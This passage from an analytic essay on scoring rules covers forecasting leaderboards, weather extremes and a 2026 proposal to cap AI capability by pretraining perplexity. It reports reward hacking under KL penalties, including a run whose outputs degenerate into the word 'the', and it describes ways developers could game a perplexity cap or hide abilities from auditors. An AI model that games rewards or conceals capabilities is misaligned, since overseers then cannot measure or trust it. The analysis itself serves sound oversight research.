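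These curves don't provide a generally safe KL limit. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N to reach a similar proxy score, so the same KL means different amounts of optimization under the two methods. At a given KL, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, and the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early.

The decline is also a puzzle for the tail theory, since light-tailed errors that are independent of quality shouldn't cause it. Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably do depend on quality. Yano and colleagues found higher variance among wrong answers, which could be one form of that dependence. Alternatively, Gao and colleagues' reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

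Later training runs, including the KL runs of Zhang and colleagues, show the same rise and fall. DeepSeek found that longer training on a preference-based reward could lead to reward hacking even with a KL penalty, and used that reward only in the last 400 steps of R1's final training stage.

Holding KL near a target doesn't remove the problem when the reward has a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on a reward model's score plus a heavy-tailed bonus based on how often the word "the" appeared. The software adjusted the penalty to steer KL toward 0.5 nats. Midway through training, the text was still reasonable but used "the" more than usual. By the end, the proxy reward had passed one billion and the answers consisted largely of that word. Clipping the reward would have prevented this.

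## Observation: forecasting leaderboards, weather services and a proposed capability limit

People who want to use an AI model's forecasts can compare models on public leaderboards. Prophet Arena and ForecastBench, two of the main ones, use the Brier score, which barely penalizes a model for being wrong about rare events.

### Scoring rules on the leaderboards

In Prophet Arena, language models give probabilities for events traded on Kalshi, a prediction market. Kalshi contracts pay $1 if something happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a 30% chance. An event such as a basketball championship contains one yes-or-no question per team. According to *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025), Prophet Arena averages the squared errors within each event and then averages over events. ForecastBench also relies mainly on this squared-error measure, the Brier score, according to Yang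 and colleagues, while a third benchmark, FutureX, scores only whether the predicted outcome was right, so forecasts that give the same outcome 60% and 100% get the same score.

A leaderboard that uses the Brier score needs no special rule for forecasts of 0 or 1, because the worst possible penalty is 1. Prophet Arena accepts any probability from 0 to 1, whereas Turtel and colleagues had to clip forecasts before applying the log score. Suppose a model gives the eventual champion among 30 teams a 0% chance instead of the correct 3%, and leaves its other forecasts unchanged. The unclipped log score would give this mistake an infinite penalty and put the model last. Under the Brier score, the model's squared error on that question rises from 0.94 to 1, which adds 0.002 to the event's score and about 0.0000014 to an average over the 1,367 events in the published results. The margins of error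 in those results are around 0.006, about 4,000 times as large.

Prophet Arena also reports the calibration error and the average return from betting $1 on every question as the model's forecasts suggest:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error | Return per $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 | 0.943 |
| Market price | 0.187 | 0.069 | 0.899 |
| Grok-4 | 0.189 | 0.043 | 0.864 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 | 0.909 |
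| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.067 | 0.883 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 | 0.805 |

The market has a better Brier score than four of the five models but a worse calibration error than all five, so whether these 2025 models forecast better than people betting their own money depends on the measure. Yang and colleagues write that the leading proprietary models consistently beat the market on both calibration and return, but in their results only GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 beat it on return. Each model also saw the current market price before forecasting, so the comparison is not purely between models and people. Only Llama-4-Scout's Brier score is clearly different from the market's.

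Calibration error is not a proper score, so this reversal doesn't show that the choice between proper scores matters. No leaderboard appears to have published rankings of the same forecasts under both the Brier and the log score. The closest evidence is an experiment by Turtel and colleagues, where changing the rule reversed the order of the two best models.

The betting return is related to the log score. Prophet Arena's rule buys "yes" if the model's probability is at least the market price q, and "no" otherwise. If the true probability is t, a dollar spent on "yes" returns t/q on average, which is a density ratio. A dollar bet on the wrong side returns |t − q|/(q(1 − q)) less on average than a dollar bet on the right side. This difference is the loss of the flood-protection users in the earlier example, multiplied by the weight that makes their total loss equal forward KL. If prices were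 spread evenly between 0 and 1, a model's average loss from wrong bets would therefore equal its forward KL from the truth.

Real prices aren't spread evenly, and the returns on bets are noisy. If an event with a 2% chance trades at 1 cent, a $1 bet on "yes" returns $2 on average, but it pays nothing 98% of the time and $100 otherwise. Claude Sonnet 4's return has a margin of error of 0.10, about three times the gap between its return and GPT-5's. The size of each bet also doesn't depend on how far the forecast is from the price, so forecasts of 2% and 90% lead to the same purchase at 1 cent.

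The calibration figures show that OpenAI's o3, the best-calibrated model, did much better than the worst one on fairly extreme forecasts, those below 10% and above 90%. But a bin that runs from 0 to 10% can hide large errors. Suppose half the forecasts in it are 0.1% and half are 8%, while events in the first group happen 4.0% of the time and events in the second happen 4.1% of the time. The average forecast and the observed frequency are both 4.05%, so the bin shows no error, although events in the first group happen 40 times as often as forecast.

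### What the base rate contributes

A raw Brier score depends heavily on how predictable the questions are. If a share b of the events happen, a forecaster who predicts b every time scores b(1 − b), which is 0.25 when b is 50% and 0.0099 when b is 1%. The second score looks excellent even though the forecaster knows nothing about any individual event.

Li, Li and Cong (2026) use this constant forecast as a baseline in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*. They gave six language models only the text of 3,000 resolved yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, another prediction market, without news or prices. On the roughly 1,500 questions that resolved from the end of June 2025 onward, the constant forecast scored 0.216. Four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. The larger of two Qwen models scored 0.210, too close to the baseline to count as better, and the smaller one scored 0.234, clearly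 worse than the baseline.

The baseline benefits from hindsight, since nobody knows the exact share of "yes" outcomes in advance. On the other hand, some of these questions resolved before the training data of the newer Claude models ended, so those models may have remembered a few answers. Neither problem changes how small the gap is. Anyone who knows how often the answer is "yes" can get more than half of the improvement from a coin flipper's score of 0.25 to 0.19.

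The study also splits the Brier score into three parts, using a decomposition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability here is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so smaller is better. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones, and larger is better. Uncertainty is b(1 − b), the score of the constant forecast. The results for Claude Opus were:

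| Part | Questions resolved by the end of 2024 | Questions resolved from mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Resolution | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| Uncertainty | 0.233 | 0.215 |
| Brier score | 0.207 | 0.193 |

Opus's Brier score was 0.014 better on the later questions, although Opus was worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones. The uncertainty term fell by 0.018, which more than accounts for the improvement. Opus's lead over the constant forecast shrank from 0.026 to 0.022. A reader who saw only the two Brier scores would have concluded that Opus forecast the later events better.

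Li, Li and Cong therefore compare models on the same questions. Moving from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.6 worsened the Brier score by 0.009 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.017), and none of their comparisons among Claude models showed a significant gain from a newer version or a more expensive tier. Scores also depend on when forecasts are made. On Prophet Arena, forecasts improve as an event approaches and news comes in, with the market improving faster than the models. Yang and colleagues drop forecasts made in the last three hours because those mostly reflect who has the latest information.

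Questions about rare events still count for less after the baseline is subtracted. Under the Brier score, perfect foresight improves on a constant base-rate forecast by 0.25 for a question with even odds and by only 0.0099 for a question with a 1% chance, so the rare question counts for about 1/25 as much. Under the log score, the improvements are 0.69 and 0.056, so it counts for about 1/12 as much. Adding rare questions can also make every forecaster's average score look better. If a leaderboard with 1,000 even-odds questions added 1,000 questions about events with a 1% chance, a forecaster who knew only those two base rates would see their Brier score improve from 0.25 to 0.13.

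### Weather and broken records

Weather was among the Claude models' best topics in the Polymarket study. Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.126 on 115 weather questions, compared with 0.186 overall. But forecasting 15% on every weather question would score about the same if 15% of them had resolved "yes", and the study does not report base rates by topic. The low score may therefore reflect either skill or a list of questions about unlikely temperatures.

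A misleading average does much more harm at a weather service, because its most important warnings concern extremes. In the rainfall comparison by Allen and colleagues, the version of the European center's forecasts with the better average CRPS had a far worse tail. AI weather models can have the same weakness because of how they are trained. Suppose tomorrow's high has a 10% chance of being 45°C and will otherwise be 35°C. A model trained to minimize squared error does best by predicting 36°C, which leaves out the dangerous case. A model that outputs a full distribution can avoid this, but errors at the extremes still have little effect on its average score.

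An AI model can also have the lower average error while failing badly on record-breaking days. Suppose its mean squared error is 3.6 on ordinary days and 25 on the one day in 1,000 that breaks a record, while a physics-based model's is 4.0 on ordinary days and 9 on the record day. The AI model's overall error is still lower, at 3.62 compared with 4.01.

Comparing the two models only on days when a record fell would reward exaggeration, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. A fairer method is to score each model's forecast, every day, of the probability that the temperature will pass the old record. Getting enough cases is difficult. Thousands of weather stations would supply many broken records, but a single heat wave can break hundreds at once, and those are hardly independent evidence.

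### Perplexity as a limit on AI capability

In November 2026 the log score became part of a debate about how fast AI should advance. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a measure for comparing developers' models and informing shared safety standards (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026) notes in a commentary that the statement refers to perplexity as a standard for measuring progress.

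Perplexity is e raised to the average log penalty per token. A model that gives every token of a text a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity of 0.69. Perplexity ranks models exactly as the log score does when the models are scored on the same text, split into the same tokens. OpenAI measured perplexity on models that had finished pretraining, where they first learn to predict text, but not the reinforcement learning that follows.

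The post included log-perplexities for 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, measured on held-out data from the company's own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to them, which show log-perplexity falling by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between log-perplexities of 0.70 and 0.68 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Under the proposal, developers would commit not to cross a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they had reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior.

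### Objections about reinforcement learning and gaming

Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by its chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published the company's own loss curve and called loss, another name for log-perplexity, "an excellent research tool", but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

One is that the measure doesn't register anything a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compares the loss of several models with their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index:

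| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same loss, but their index scores were 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, interprets OpenAI's data the same way, since pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

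Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that, among reasoning models with downloadable weights, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as at the frontier of these models, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. If that carried over to the leading closed models, a perplexity cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that it would carry over neatly, because developers under a cap would put more effort into everything the cap doesn't cover.

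Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers toward reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of misaligned behavior than pretraining. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to recent incidents.

Kaplan also objects that developers could easily make their loss look worse, by changing the training or the format of the test, without weakening the model. Even if nobody tries to cheat, losses are hard to compare across developers. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. If a passage has a total log penalty of 900, a model that splits it into 1,000 tokens has a log-perplexity of 0.90, while one that splits it into 1,300 has 0.69 and appears to have reached Pachocki's window. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, though developers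 would still have to agree on a test text.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that companies would keep discovering better training methods under the cap and could use them all at once if it were lifted or broken. They still support the proposal because they expect auditors to catch the worst gaming and think an incomplete limit is better than none. That seems reasonable if the limit is combined with others, but on its own it would have allowed the whole rise from GPT-4o to o3.

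### Objections about rare tokens

None of Kaplan's objections depends on how the log score treats rare events. Larsen and colleagues raise one that does, although they present it as a kind of gaming. They argue that a company could surely build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, and that this model would have infinite perplexity. This is Selten's complaint about the log score, applied to a capability limit. The severe penalty for assigning zero probability to something that then happens encourages forecasters to be cautious, but it could let a company evade a limit that treats high perplexity as a sign of low capability.

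An infinite score would be obvious, but a smaller increase might not be. Suppose certain tokens make up 1% of the test text, and a developer makes each of them 22,000 times less probable than it would otherwise be. This raises the log-perplexity by up to 0.1, equivalent to about eight months of progress at the 2026 pace. The model could be just as useful for any work that doesn't need those tokens.

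An auditor could blend each model's probabilities with a 1% share of a fixed table of token frequencies. This raises an unmanipulated model's log-perplexity by at most 0.01. A token that makes up 0.1% of the text could then contribute no more than 0.012, however improbable the model made it. But a token that makes up 1% could still contribute 0.09, so blending prevents infinite scores but not moderately inflated ones. Larsen and colleagues suggest a more thorough check, a short round of extra training meant to bring out abilities the developer has hidden.

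Overconfidence can raise perplexity with no intent to deceive. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that perplexity won't always select the more accurate model, because it favors a more confident model only if accuracy rises to match. Suppose two models make a series of two-way choices. One is right 90% of the time and always 90% confident, so its average log penalty is 0.33. The other is right 92% of the time but always 99% confident, so its penalty is 0.38. The second model is more accurate, but a perplexity limit would treat it as less capable because of the 8% of cases in which it is confidently wrong.

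A more serious problem for a capability limit is that an important ability may depend on very few tokens. Most tokens in a long program or proof are routine, and a handful of steps decide whether it works. Suppose one in 10,000 tokens is decisive, and a new model gives those tokens a probability of 50% where its predecessor gave 1%. Log-perplexity falls by only 0.0004, a fifth of the tiny gap between GPT-4o and o3. But the chance of completing a task with one decisive step rises from 1% to 50%, and with two such steps it rises from 0.01% to 25%. Slightly better guesses about punctuation could lower log-perplexity by the same amount. The coverage profile instead emphasizes large errors, since it counts how often a model badly underrates an answer.

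Measurement noise makes such small changes even harder to detect. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out data set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the recent acceleration is partly an artifact of the measurement.

Developers could measure perplexity separately on text where decisive steps are common, such as solutions to hard security problems. But they would first have to know which abilities to look for. Perplexity appeals to Pachocki partly because it doesn't require this knowledge. He writes of future capabilities, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". Alongside loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.
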